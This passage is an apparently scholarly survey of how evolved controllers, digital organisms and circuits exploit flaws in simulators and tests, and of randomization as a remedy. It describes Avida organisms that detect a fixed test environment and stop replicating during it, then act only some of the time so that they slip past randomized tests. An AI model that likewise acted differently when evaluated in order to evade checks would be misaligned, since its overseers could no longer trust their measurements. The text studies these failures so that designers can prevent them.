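Average scores are also insensitive to rare settings. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse in a maze that is rewarded for reaching the cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner of nearly every training maze, so a policy that always runs to that corner does almost as well as one that looks for the cheese. They prove that if scores range from 0 to 1 and training guarantees only an average score within ε of the best, it may produce the corner policy whenever the cheese is elsewhere in a fraction ε or less of the mazes. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1 percent of mazes, training to within 0.01 of the best average score isn't enough to rule out the corner policy.

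One remedy is to minimize the policy's largest regret across settings. Regret is the difference between the best score any policy could get in a setting and the score this policy gets. An adversary looks for mazes where regret is high, and training concentrates on those. For a policy that has learned to run to the corner instead of to the cheese, these are the mazes with the cheese somewhere else. In theory, a policy that comes within ε of the smallest possible worst regret also comes within ε of the best score under any new mix of the same mazes. In experiments with simple maze-like worlds, domain randomization produced policies with the wrong goal. Regret-based training did so less often, but still sometimes failed.

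The proof assumes that the reward is right in the revealing settings. If the reward counts exploiting a bug as success, minimizing regret could make matters worse. The table applies the three objectives to the walker, assuming that the bug works in a tenth of the settings and that the check carries no penalty and is always right.

| Behaviour | Average score | Worst-tenth score | Largest regret |
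|---|---|---|---|
| Always walk | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Always tap | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Tap only if the bug works | 64 | 60 | 0 |

Under the worst-tenth score, the conditional exploit ties with walking, and it falls behind if checking lowers its score at all. Under regret, the conditional exploit is the perfect policy, because the best possible score on a faulty floor is the 100 earned by tapping. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in unusual settings, and leave that problem to future work. For a designer worried about undiscovered bugs, the worst-fraction score looks safer.

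### What the theory guarantees

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove limits on how much worse a policy trained in randomized simulators can perform in the real world than the best real-world policy. In the simplest case, one of M simulators matches reality exactly, and training finds the policy with the best average performance over all M.

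For the central step of the proof, suppose some policy, however impractical, falls short of the best possible score by at most C in each of M simulators. Its total shortfall is then at most MC. The policy with the best average score has a total shortfall no larger than that. Since no shortfall is negative, its shortfall in any one simulator, including the one that matches reality, is also at most MC.

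What remains is to find a policy with a small C. If the simulators differ clearly from one another, Chen and colleagues use a policy that tries a few informative actions, eliminates the simulators that don't fit the results, and then plays the best strategy for the one that is left. The loss then grows only as a power of the logarithm of T, the number of steps in the trial. If some simulators are nearly indistinguishable, the loss is at most of the order of

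D √(M³ T log(MT)),

where D limits the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The total loss still grows with the length of the trial, but the loss per step shrinks towards zero.

This guarantee applies whichever of the M simulators is the real one, so it must also hold if the real one is faulty. Suppose a bug in that simulator lets a policy earn a fixed amount more per step than any legitimate behaviour. A policy that ignored the bug would lose that amount at every step, and in a long enough trial its loss would exceed the limit. Under these assumptions, perfect training on varied conditions leads to a conditional exploit, because the policy with the best average must exploit the bug where it exists and behave well where it doesn't.

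The assumptions are strong, because reality never matches a simulator exactly and real training rarely finds the best possible policy. The policy also needs a memory of what has happened in the trial, since otherwise it can't work out which simulator it is in. The limit on D excludes a walker that falls over and has no sequence of actions that would return it to standing. Chen and his co-workers show that without this limit, the loss can grow in direct proportion to the length of the trial.

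The result for infinitely many simulators is closer to practice, where friction can take any value in a range. It requires similar simulators to give similar scores near the real one, and its limit on the loss is inversely proportional to the chance of drawing a simulator close to reality. That chance can be tiny: if each of the 21 settings for the ball-balancing plate independently had an even chance of being close, all of them would be close only once in about two million draws. The real plate worked anyway, so the guarantee seems far too pessimistic to help engineers decide how widely to randomize.

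### Exploits that work in every setting

If a trick works in every setting, p is 1 and the break-even condition reduces to G < H. A tap that scores 100 points then beats walking, which scores 60, whether policies are judged on their average, their worst tenth of settings or their single worst setting. More trials don't help, since luck plays no part in the result. SPOTA's stopping rule would not catch the problem either, because the candidate and all 20 retrained copies would use the same trick. The differences between them would be small, so training would stop with the trick still in use.

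A bug stays exploitable in every simulator when they all run the same faulty code and none of the randomized settings disturbs it. SPOTA's guarantee and the theorems of Chen and his co-workers don't cover this case, because both require the real world to be among the possible draws, or at least close to some of them. Nick Jakobi's rule addresses the problem directly by varying everything the simulator doesn't model accurately, which makes those features unreliable.

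One way to vary the code itself is to train in more than one physics engine. In their review of randomized simulators, Muratore and colleagues report that engines differ notably even for simple rigid bodies, which they noticed when they moved a policy from the Vortex engine to Bullet and back. Friction and contact models are among the usual causes. If half of the walker's trials ran in an engine without the faulty collision code, p would fall from 1 to 0.5 and always tapping would average 50, less than walking. A walker that could tell the engines apart might still tap in one and walk in the other.

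A second physics engine would not help with an objective exploit such as flipping the Lego block, which earns the reward even when the physics is correct.

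## Jakobi's method: make everything unmodelled unreliable

Nick Jakobi worked out his rule at the University of Sussex in the 1990s. In earlier experiments there, one evolved robot controller had come to depend on a simulator with no noise, and another on a simulator with too much. Noise here means small random errors in sensor readings and wheel movements, which every real robot has.

### Too little noise and too much

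Roboticists already suspected that a simulator should include noise, but didn't know how much. Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey had suggested adding more noise than a real robot has, as an "envelope" that might hide the simulator's errors. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested the idea in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995) using the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. Its eight infrared sensors detect nearby objects and can also measure light.

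Jakobi and his colleagues built a careful simulator, fitting its equations to measurements of the robot's motors and sensors. Then they evolved neural networks for two tasks: covering as much ground as possible in a small arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders, and approaching a desk lamp. For each task they did five evolutionary runs without simulated noise, five with noise at the level they had measured, and five with twice that much. They loaded the thirty resulting controllers onto the real robot and scored each one out of 10 for how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour.

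| Noise in the simulator | Average match, obstacle avoidance | Average match, light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as measured | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Measured noise gave the best match on both tasks. But the marks were subjective, and the experimenters were marking their own robots. Individual marks also overlapped, ranging from 6 to 10 with measured noise and from 4 to 8 with none. Each average comes from only five runs, so one light seeker's mark of 2 accounts for much of the low score in the bottom right of the table.

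The individual failures are more informative than the averages. One controller that evolved without noise always turned exactly ninety degrees in simulation, which took it repeatedly around the room. The real robot's turns were never exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off this circuit. Its network was also blind to obstacles on one side, and the robot eventually hit them.

The light seeker with the mark of 2 had evolved with double noise. It had one light sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received so little light that at least one reading fell below the network's threshold and counted as zero. In the simulator, the extra noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold at once, and the robot moved forward. With realistic noise this hardly ever happened. The robot had looked close to perfect in simulation,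 but the real one jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp, and sometimes backed away into the rear wall.

### Why noise can be exploited

Noise is random, so it may seem odd that a controller could depend on it. One can write a simulated sensor reading as

reading = true value + σ × ε,

where ε is a new random number at every update and σ sets the size of the noise. No controller can predict ε. But if σ is the same in every trial, a controller can count on large errors turning up sooner or later, as the light seeker did.

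Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that designers should change the simulator between trials as well as adding noise during them. Each trial still needs ordinary noise because real sensors are noisy, but σ should vary between trials. A controller that needs large errors to move would then get stuck in the quieter trials and score badly.

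The hypothesis in the title is that a simulator can be very inaccurate and incomplete and still produce controllers that work on a real robot, as long as it varies in the right ways and the controllers reliably score well in it. This was a big change from the 1995 work, which relied on careful measurement.

### What a controller may rely on

No simulator can include everything in the real world, and whatever it does include will be slightly wrong. Jakobi treated these as separate problems. He first divided the simulator into a base set and implementation aspects. The base set is the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the designers choose to model as a basis for the behaviour, such as how the wheels respond to motor commands. Implementation aspects are everything else in the simulator that a controller could come to depend on. The program needs these details to run, but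 they have no basis in reality.

The same line of code can contain both base set and implementation aspects. Suppose the designers know that a sensor reads somewhere between 0 and 13 when it points at a dark wall, but don't know how the readings vary within that range. The program has to return something, so a programmer might have it always return 7. The range from 0 to 13 belongs to the base set, while the constant 7 is an implementation aspect. A controller that evolved with this constant might not recognize a dark wall when the sensor reads 3.

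Jakobi argued that a controller will transfer to the real robot if it is base set exclusive and base set robust. A controller is base set exclusive if its behaviour depends on the base set and nothing else in the simulator. It is base set robust if it still works when the model of the base set is somewhat wrong. Jakobi counted a controller as transferring if the real robot did the task reliably, even if it moved differently than in simulation.

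A controller that uses only what the designers modelled, and tolerates the errors in the model, should work almost by definition. The question is whether random variation produces such controllers.

### The method step by step

A year later, Jakobi, in *Running Across the Reality Gap*, broke the procedure into seven steps:

1. Define the behaviour precisely, including the conditions in which the robot must perform it.
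2. Choose the base set by working out which real features matter to that behaviour.
3. Model how those features affect one another and respond to the robot's motors. The model has to be right only while the robot is doing the task properly.
4. Model how they affect the robot's sensors, in enough detail to make the task possible.
5. Write a score that gives full marks only for doing the task reliably, and use enough trials to expose controllers that were lucky.
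6. Redraw every implementation aspect at random for each trial, so widely that a controller can score reliably only by ignoring it.
7. Redraw every base set aspect as well, but by less. The range should cover the likely error in the model without being so wide that nothing evolves.

The last two steps have different aims. A controller should ignore the implementation aspects, so their exact values hardly matter as long as they are unpredictable. But it has to use the base set, so those values must stay roughly right. Jakobi set their ranges using the designer's estimate of how inaccurate the model is.

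He called the result a minimal simulation. Since most of it can be crude, it is quick to write and quick to run.

Jakobi says the hardest part is spotting the implementation aspects, because many are accidental by-products of the modelling. If a designer overlooks one, it stays fixed and a controller can exploit it. Still, the designer needs to know less than when patching a single exploit. With the twitching walker, a programmer would only have to recognize that the simulator's collisions may be inaccurate, without finding the faulty collision code.

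Step 6 has another gap. In the journal version of the 1997 paper, Jakobi concedes that all the random versions of a feature may still have something in common, which a controller could use. He thought this was unlikely to matter because controllers that ignore a very unreliable feature would evolve much more easily. The same argument applies to conditional exploits. It is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out either problem.

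### A T-maze made from two corridors

Jakobi first tried the method on a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. As the robot drove up the stem, a lamp shone on it from the left or the right. At the junction, the robot had to turn towards the side the lamp had been on, so its network had to retain that information after the light had gone.

The simulator consisted of about 300 lines of code and two look-up tables, one with 72 numbers and the other with 80. It modelled two straight corridors instead of a T-maze, because the Khepera's infrared sensors have a range of about 8 centimetres, and at that range nearly all of a T-maze looks like a straight corridor. When the simulated robot reached the end of the first corridor, the simulator moved it to the middle of the second, facing the wall. The view ahead and to either side was the same as at a junction, but there was a solid wall behind the robot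 where a real maze has an opening.

That wall was an implementation aspect. In some trials the sensors pointing at it gave their maximum reading, in others a low one, and in others random values. These features also changed from trial to trial:

| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Side of the lamp | Left or right |
| Width of the corridors | 13 to 23 cm |
| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm |
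| Length of the lit section | 2 to 12 cm |
| Starting direction | Up to 22.5 degrees either side of straight ahead |
| Error in wheel speeds | Up to 1 cm per second either way |
| Scaled distance beyond which an infrared sensor reads zero | 7.1 to 10.1 |
| Scaled distance within which it gives its maximum reading | 4.1 to 6.1 |

The first five are implementation aspects and the last three belong to the base set. If the first corridor had always been the same length, a controller might have turned after a fixed time without sensing the junction. The error in wheel speeds made the robot curve when it should have gone straight, so a controller had to keep correcting its course.

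The infrared sensors respond to a whole arc, not just to what is directly in front of them. To allow for this, the simulator replaced the true distance to a wall, d centimetres, with 10 + (d − 10)/3. Jakobi chose the 3 fairly arbitrarily, without accurate measurement, because it gave roughly the right behaviour. For the 1995 simulator, the team had instead traced ten rays from each sensor and fitted the results to real readings.

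Each controller's score was its average over ten trials of 15 seconds. Good controllers evolved after about 1,000 generations, which took four hours. The same number of trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi ran one of the controllers on a real Khepera 60 times, 20 times in each of three corridor widths, and it succeeded every time. One corridor was 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in training.

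With no failures in 60 independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that this controller fails less than about 5 percent of the time in such mazes. Controllers from other runs may have been worse. The experiment shows that a very crude simulator can be good enough, but Jakobi didn't report evolving a controller in the same simulator with the variation switched off, so it's hard to say how much of the success was due to the randomization.

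### Finding a triangle under flashing lamps

The second test began with a failure on a real machine. The Sussex gantry robot hangs from an overhead frame, which moves it around an arena as if it had wheels, and a rotating mirror reflects the view into its camera. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, evolved controllers on this robot without a simulator. In the hardest task, the robot had to approach a white paper triangle on the wall and ignore a white rectangle next to it.

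Evolving on the real machine avoids the reality gap, but controllers can still come to depend on the conditions in one laboratory. Controllers that evolved during the day worked poorly under artificial light at night, and vice versa. Each evaluation took only about three minutes, too short for the daylight to change much. In an easier task with one target, some controllers depended on other things they could see in the arena. When the team changed the starting position or moved the target, these robots tended to chase spots of reflected light on the walls.

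Harvey and colleagues responded by shielding the gantry from most of the daylight, and they planned to vary the lighting during each trial. The shielding fixed the immediate problem and let the experiments continue, but the controllers still depended just as much on the light they had evolved in. Jakobi reports that the controllers for the shape task succeeded about 80 percent of the time in the right lighting, a figure he got from Husbands in a personal communication. They failed if somebody opened the blinds or had the wrong overhead lights on.

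The group then hung lamps above the arena that switched on and off at different frequencies. People at Sussex called them the disco lights. The existing controllers failed completely under these lights, and by 1997 nobody had evolved a controller on the real gantry that could cope with them.

Each pixel of the robot's camera image had a brightness from 0 to 15. Under the disco lights, a pixel pointed at the black wall nearly always read between 0 and 13, and one pointed at a white shape read 14 or 15. Jakobi's simulator did not model the lamps. Its base set consisted only of those ranges and a simple model of how the robot moved.

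How the brightness varied within each range was an implementation aspect. At the start of each trial, the simulator picked whether the values would change at random about every two seconds, change only when the robot turned, or stay constant. Pixels that pointed at the floor or ceiling could read anything from 0 to 15. A controller could therefore rely on the shapes being brighter than the wall, but not on any pattern in how the brightness varied.

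The gantry was also in poor mechanical condition. Its mirror was slightly warped and sat at the wrong angle, and its loose drive belts failed to transmit some of the motor commands. Jakobi randomized these faults rather than repairing them or measuring them for the simulator. In each trial he tilted the simulated view by 1 to 8 degrees, moved the corners of the shapes sideways by up to 5 centimetres, and varied how slowly the robot responded to commands.

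He then ran one evolved controller on the real gantry with the disco lights on. It reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right, and in 97 of 100 with it on the left. In three of the five failures, the robot missed the triangle on its first turn and ran out of time. In another, Jakobi's body had blocked the lamps. He couldn't explain the fifth, in which the robot drove into a wall.

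### How good the gantry comparison is

The 80 percent and 97.5 percent figures aren't directly comparable because the lighting was different. The fair comparison is under the disco lights, where the older controllers failed and the new one nearly always succeeded. But much else had changed between the two experiments.

| | Evolved on the real gantry | Evolved in the randomized simulator |
|---|---|---|
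| Visual inputs | Averages over circular patches | Single pixels |
| Controllers per generation | 30 | 100 |
| Generations on the shape task | About 15 | About 6,000 |
| Success in steady lighting | About 80% | Not reported |
| Success under the disco lights | Failed completely | 195 of 200 trials |

The most serious difference is the network. Jakobi first rebuilt the original networks and evolutionary algorithm to make a direct comparison. Run after run produced no reliable controller in the randomized simulator, so he replaced them. He doesn't report trying the new networks on the real gantry or in a simulator without variation, so part of the improvement may come from the new networks.

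The new controllers also evolved through far more evaluations. Six thousand generations of 100 controllers is 600,000 evaluations, compared with about 450 on the real gantry, although the older population had already evolved on easier tasks. This is partly a benefit of the method, since only a fast simulator makes so many evaluations possible. But more evaluations in one fixed kind of light would probably not have prepared the older controllers for flashing lamps.

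Jakobi also knew what the test would be. His simulator left out nearly everything about the disco lights, but it included the ranges the camera saw under them (0 to 13 and 14 to 15), which mattered most for the task. The older controllers, by contrast, had evolved in steady light.

Still, the order of events is unusually helpful, because the team tried a point fix before randomization. They applied it after a first failure, the controllers failed again when the lighting changed, and a randomized simulator then produced a controller that worked on the real machine. This is good evidence that the whole approach worked, but weaker evidence that randomization was the decisive part. As with the T-maze, the evidence also comes from a single evolved controller, however many times Jakobi ran it.

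### When nothing evolves

The method's main drawback is that no reliable controller evolves if the variation is too wide for the search to handle. The original gantry networks are an example. Jakobi concluded that they could not be robust enough to deal with so much uncertainty, since a controller in the simulator had to cope with a range of mirrors and belts, while the real gantry had only one mirror and one set of belts.

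A less accurate simulator needs wider variation to cover its errors, and wider variation needs a more capable network or search, which limits how crude the simulator can be. Too much variation is easy to notice because scores stay low in simulation, whereas designers discover too little variation only when a robot that scored well in simulation fails in reality.

A minimal simulation also rules out some good solutions, because evolution can use only the features the designers chose, and not the others it could use in the real world, including ones they never thought of. Jakobi saw an advantage in this, and gave the example of a well-known (and possibly apocryphal) military network that learned to tell photographs with tanks from those without. It had really learned to recognize the time of day, because all the tank pictures were taken in the morning. He argued that such a network could not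 evolve in a minimal simulation, but that is true only if the designer realizes that the time of day has to vary.

### An eight-legged robot

Jakobi later evolved controllers for an octopod, an eight-legged robot with sixteen motors. It had to walk around, turn away from objects that its infrared sensors detected, and back away from anything it bumped into. An accurate simulator would have to calculate what happens when the robot's legs collide or its belly drags along the floor. Jakobi left out both calculations because neither event happens when the robot walks properly.

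Jakobi's simulator was clearly wrong about bad walking. Even a leg in the air pushed the robot along a little, though less the higher it was. So to go as fast as possible, a controller had to lift the legs that were swinging the wrong way and keep the others firmly on the ground, which is also how a real octopod should walk. The score included penalties for losing balance and dragging the belly.

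Jakobi put four sensor situations in random order but varied nothing else from trial to trial, because he judged that it wasn't necessary. The experiment therefore supports his idea of modelling only what successful behaviour needs, but it hardly tests randomization. He dealt with the simulator's errors by making sure that exploiting them never scored higher than walking. When that is possible, the designer doesn't need to make the errors unreliable.

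Reliable controllers evolved in almost every run, and Jakobi reports that they worked on the real robot, though he does not say how many trials he ran. In an early version, a bug applied the balance penalty more or less at random. Controllers from that version also walked satisfactorily, so the penalty may not have been essential.

### Other researchers' tests

Simulators at the time usually gave each sensor its own independent errors. Meeden (1998) tested this assumption in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* by putting two real light sensors an inch apart, and found that their readings often rose and fell together. The correlation was 0.85 with a bulb two feet away, and 0.98 in a room with the shades drawn and the lights off.

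This matters for a robot that steers by comparing its left and right sensors. If the noise in each reading has variance σ² and the correlation between them is r, the noise in the difference has variance

2σ²(1 − r).

When r is 0.85, this is 0.3σ², whereas independent noise gives 2σ². A simulator could therefore have the right amount of noise in each sensor but nearly seven times the correct variance in the comparison the controller uses.

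Meeden evolved Khepera controllers to keep the robot facing a light. Performance fell sharply on the real robot, whether the simulated noise was independent or partly shared between sensors. After some further evolution on the real robot, controllers started with 5 percent partly shared noise scored 0.795, and those started with 5 percent independent noise scored 0.763. Scores were slightly lower with 10 percent noise of either kind.

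This broadly agrees with the 1995 finding that realistic noise works best. It doesn't test Jakobi's later rule, because the noise level stayed the same across trials. Meeden thought minimal simulations were promising, but pointed out that they limit what evolution can discover.

A later criticism is that the method takes a lot of work and must be redone for every problem. In *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, Stanton tried the simpler alternative of adding small random changes to a controller's network weights each time the program built it. This requires no decisions about which parts of the simulator to vary. A simulated four-legged robot had to climb over a wall, and Stanton then randomized the floor's friction to represent an unfamiliar world.

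Controllers evolved without the weight changes got significantly worse when friction varied, while those evolved with the changes did not. However, the controllers evolved with weight changes were already better under normal friction. A randomly chosen result from that group beat one from the other group about 75 percent of the time under normal friction and about 76 percent of the time when friction varied. Stanton proposes the technique as a substitute for varying the base set, and doesn't claim that it stops controllers from relying on implementation aspects. The test took place entirely in simulation.

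Neither Meeden nor Stanton repeated the T-maze or the gantry task both with and without variation between trials, which would be the most direct way to measure what the variation contributed.

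## Randomized tests for digital organisms and evolved circuits

Jakobi's method depends on the designer noticing every feature that a controller might rely on. Designers can miss one even when they randomize another. For example, Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune randomized which foods were poisonous in a simulation of learning, but left the order of the foods fixed.

### Food and poison in turn

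They were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it has learned when it learns something new. Their networks controlled simulated agents that met a series of objects and chose whether to eat each one. Eating food brought a reward, and eating poison brought a punishment. The network's connections could change during the agent's lifetime, and each object appeared several times, so an agent could learn from experience, for example, that apples were safe and mushrooms were not.

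The researchers wanted agents to learn which objects were poisonous within their own lifetimes, so they changed the poisonous objects at random in every generation. A network with an inborn preference for apples would then do well in one generation and badly in another. To the researchers' surprise, high-scoring networks evolved that had almost no connections or internal neurons and seemed to recognize poison while ignoring most of their sensory input.

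Lehman and colleagues, whose collection favours striking stories, explain that food and poison always alternated, so a network only had to reverse its last correct response. It ate one object and refused the next without needing to identify either. Changing which objects were poisonous did not affect this strategy, because food and poison still alternated.

They then randomized the order, which easily solved the problem. If each object is equally likely to be food or poison, regardless of the one before, the alternating rule is right only half the time. Shuffling a fixed set of n foods and n poisons leaves a slight pattern, because the next object is of the opposite kind with probability n/(2n − 1), which is about 57 percent when there are four of each. A network that learns which objects are poisonous can do much better than that.

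The researchers could also have patched this one exploit by replacing the alternation with another fixed sequence, but networks might then have evolved to follow the new sequence. Nobody seems to have tried this, so randomization succeeded here as a first remedy rather than after a patch had failed.

### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during a test

Charles Ofria also randomized the feature that an exploit depended on, but a different exploit replaced it. He was working with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves inside a computer, sometimes with mutations. The programs that replicate fastest leave the most descendants, and there is no separate score. In Avida, an organism that performs certain tasks on its inputs can execute its code faster, and so replicate faster.

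Ofria wanted to know how organisms adapt to a high mutation rate. A lineage might do well because it performs tasks and replicates quickly, or because mutations rarely damage its code. To study the second effect alone, he tried to stop replication rates from rising. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and kept the rest.

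Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test environment gave every mutant the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to recognize these inputs and stop replicating when they received them. The test therefore measured no replication, while the organisms replicated quickly in the population. This conditional exploit was durable because once a lineage halted during the test, the test could no longer detect further increases in its speed.

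Ofria responded by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution that the organisms encountered normally, so they could no longer detect the test from its inputs. This helped, but replication rates still rose because organisms evolved that performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of getting through the test, and could then benefit from the task afterwards.

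Lehman and colleagues don't explain how a program acted at random, but the new inputs could have made this possible. For instance, a program that performs a task only when its first input is even will perform it about half the time. If the organisms did something like this, the randomized inputs that stopped the first exploit also supplied the randomness for the next one.

### Why half the time is the best hedge

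A simple model, which is only an illustration and not part of Ofria's work, shows why acting half the time pays. Suppose an organism performs a task with probability q, whether it is in the test or in the population. It survives the test only if it doesn't perform the task there, which has probability 1 − q. It then performs the task in the population with probability q. The chance that both happen is

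q(1 − q).

This chance is zero for an organism that never performs the task and for one that always does. Its slope is 1 − 2q, so it peaks at 25 percent when q = ½. An organism that performs the task either 10 or 90 percent of the time has only a 9 percent chance.

When the test inputs were fixed, an organism could refrain in every test and perform the task everywhere else, so its chance of doing both was 100 percent. In this model, randomizing the inputs lowers the best possible chance to 25 percent. That fits what Ofria saw, since his change helped but didn't solve the problem.

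He could also have tested each mutant several times. Suppose a mutant performs the task with probability q on each run. If the system runs k tests with fresh inputs and deletes a mutant that performs the task in any of them, the chance that a mutant survives testing and then performs the task on its next run becomes q(1 − q)ᵏ, which peaks at q = 1/(k + 1).

| Tests per mutant | Best q | Chance of passing and then performing the task |
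|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 25% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 15% |
| 10 | 1/11 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 1/101 | 0.4% |

More tests reduce the advantage of hedging, but an organism that sometimes performs the task always does better than one that never does. The model may understate this advantage. Ofria's system tested only mutants, so exact copies of a survivor could benefit from the task without facing another test. A high mutation rate would limit this benefit, because more offspring would be mutants.

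### Measuring replication in the population

Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. This fix didn't depend on the test environment.

Tracking each lineage was a third kind of remedy. Changing the inputs had made the test harder to recognize, but the system still used a brief test to predict how an organism would behave elsewhere. Tracking measured the replication rate that Ofria wanted to control, so an organism could appear slow only by replicating slowly. In the model, performing the task in the population no longer benefits an organism at any value of q, because the system detects the extra speed there.

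The remedy works only if designers can observe the real behaviour continuously and intervene in time. Ofria could do both because his organisms lived in a computer, but someone testing an expensive robot might not detect a bad policy until it had broken the machine.

The case would best support randomization if the random inputs had come after the more direct fix, but they came before it. Lehman and colleagues don't give replication rates for the three stages, so it's unclear how much the random inputs achieved.

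### A circuit that depended on one chip

Like the controllers on the Sussex gantry, a circuit evolved on real hardware can come to depend on that particular machine. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, who like Jakobi worked at Sussex, evolved circuits on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of many small cells whose functions and connections software can change. His paper *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a circuit that had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

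Evolution could use a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's cells, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had no clock and no external components to help it measure time. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds, and many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson tested each circuit with five half-second bursts of each tone. He randomized their order every time, so no circuit could succeed by alternating as Ellefsen's networks did. The score was

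fitness = (1/10) × |k₁S₁ − k₁₀S₁₀|,

where S₁ and S₁₀ are the total output readings for the 1-kilohertz and 10-kilohertz bursts, and k₁ and k₁₀ are constants.

With both constants set to 1, evolution got stuck on useless circuits that connected the input to the output. The measuring equipment gave slightly different readings at the two frequencies, so even a plain connection earned a small score. Thompson successfully patched this single exploit by adjusting the constants until such a circuit scored zero. The ratio of the adjusted constants implies that the readings had differed by only about 0.7 percent.

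After 5,000 generations of 50 circuits each, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Only 32 cells mattered to its behaviour. Some of them had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. They may have affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Gordon and Bentley report in *On Evolvable Hardware* that after months of analysis, researchers still did not fully understand some of the circuit's mechanisms.

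The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended on the physical properties of its components, which change with temperature. During evolution the chip had stayed within about 5 degrees of 31.2°C, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Thompson then tested the circuit at temperatures outside that range.

| Chip temperature | How Thompson produced it | Fault in the output |
|---|---|---|
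| 23.5°C | Opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening | Brief pulses to 5 volts during the 1-kilohertz tone |
| 43.0°C | Put a 60-watt bulb near the chip | Brief pulses to 0 volts during the 10-kilohertz tone |

Thompson also moved the population to another part of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7 percent of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations there, the population again included a perfect circuit. When Thompson moved this population back to the original position, the best circuit's score fell again, although another circuit worked perfectly there. Further evolution in one new position had produced a circuit that depended on its location, just as the first one had. Gordon and Bentley add that the original design did not transfer to another chip either.

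Whether this counts as an exploit is debatable. Thompson wanted evolution to use the chip's physical properties freely, and the circuit did distinguish the tones. The dependence is an artefact exploit only if the goal is a design that works on any chip of the same type.

The chip's maker later discontinued it, and other manufacturers kept their configuration formats secret, which halted this line of work for years. Engineers eventually worked out the format of a cheap modern chip, and Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used it to revive the experiments. They first loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model at room temperature. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 megahertz, a difference of about 6 percent, even though the oscillator had not evolved to suit a particular chip.

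Whitley and colleagues then evolved a circuit to produce pulses at a chosen frequency. Its output was unsteady even on the chip it evolved on, varying from the target by as much as 100 hertz. On two other chips it produced no output, and on a third it ran at a completely different frequency of about 30 kilohertz. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output disappeared. At 7°C, the circuit produced nothing for several minutes until the chip warmed up. It worked as before once the chip returned to its usual temperature.

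This is good evidence that modern chips have the same problem, although the experiments used a different task and only a few chips. The experiments didn't test a remedy, because the circuits evolved on one chip under one set of conditions.

### Evolving on several chips at once

Thompson had proposed a remedy in his original paper. He planned to score each circuit on how well it worked across about ten chips from different manufacturing batches, kept at different temperatures and run at varying supply voltages. He acknowledged that no set of chips could cover every combination, but thought it might be easier for evolution to find a general solution than one that suited each chip separately. Jakobi made much the same argument about unreliable features in a simulator.

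Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, took up the idea. He called the range of conditions the circuit should tolerate its operational envelope, and the equipment that imposed them the Evolvatron. Gordon and Bentley list seven features of the envelope:

- temperature
- power supply
- differences in manufacture
- the chip's packaging
- nearby electronics
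- the load on the output
- the circuit's position on the chip

Thompson evolved the final population from the tone experiment further on five chips held at the limits of the envelope. Gordon and Bentley report that some robustness evolved in four out of five cases, but they don't explain what a case was or how wide a range of temperatures the circuits could handle. They also don't say whether Thompson tried the circuits on a sixth chip, which would have been the clearest test.

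The result is encouraging but not conclusive. The conditions were varied but not redrawn at random, so a circuit could still have suited those particular five chips. Even if each of the seven features had only two possible values, there would be 128 combinations, and five chips can cover only five of them at a time. Still, the sequence of experiments is fairly close to one that would show the value of variation, since evolving in one new position had only produced a new dependence. The match is inexact because Thompson had moved the population to investigate the problem, not to fix it.

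The main known drawback is the extra equipment. The first experiment needed about five seconds to evaluate each circuit. Testing every circuit under five conditions in turn would have lengthened the experiment from two or three weeks to at least ten, not counting the time to heat and cool the chip. Using five chips in parallel avoids most of that delay but requires more hardware and a way to control each chip's conditions. Gordon and Bentley don't report how many extra generations the robust circuits took to evolve, or whether those circuits used more cells.

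In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, Thompson and Layzell (2000) again evolved a circuit across the operational envelope, but gave it an optional 6-megahertz clock signal. The resulting circuit used the clock and behaved exactly the same in a digital simulation as on the chip, whereas the original tone circuit had never worked in simulation. This suggests that the new circuit relied on ordinary digital logic, which is much less sensitive to small differences between chips.

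The clock makes it harder to say what caused the improvement. It lets a circuit measure time without relying on delays in its own cells, so it might have helped even on a single chip. A run with the clock but without the varied conditions would have separated the two effects. As Gordon and Bentley describe it, the 1998 experiment had no added clock, so it is the better test of varied conditions, although its result was vague.

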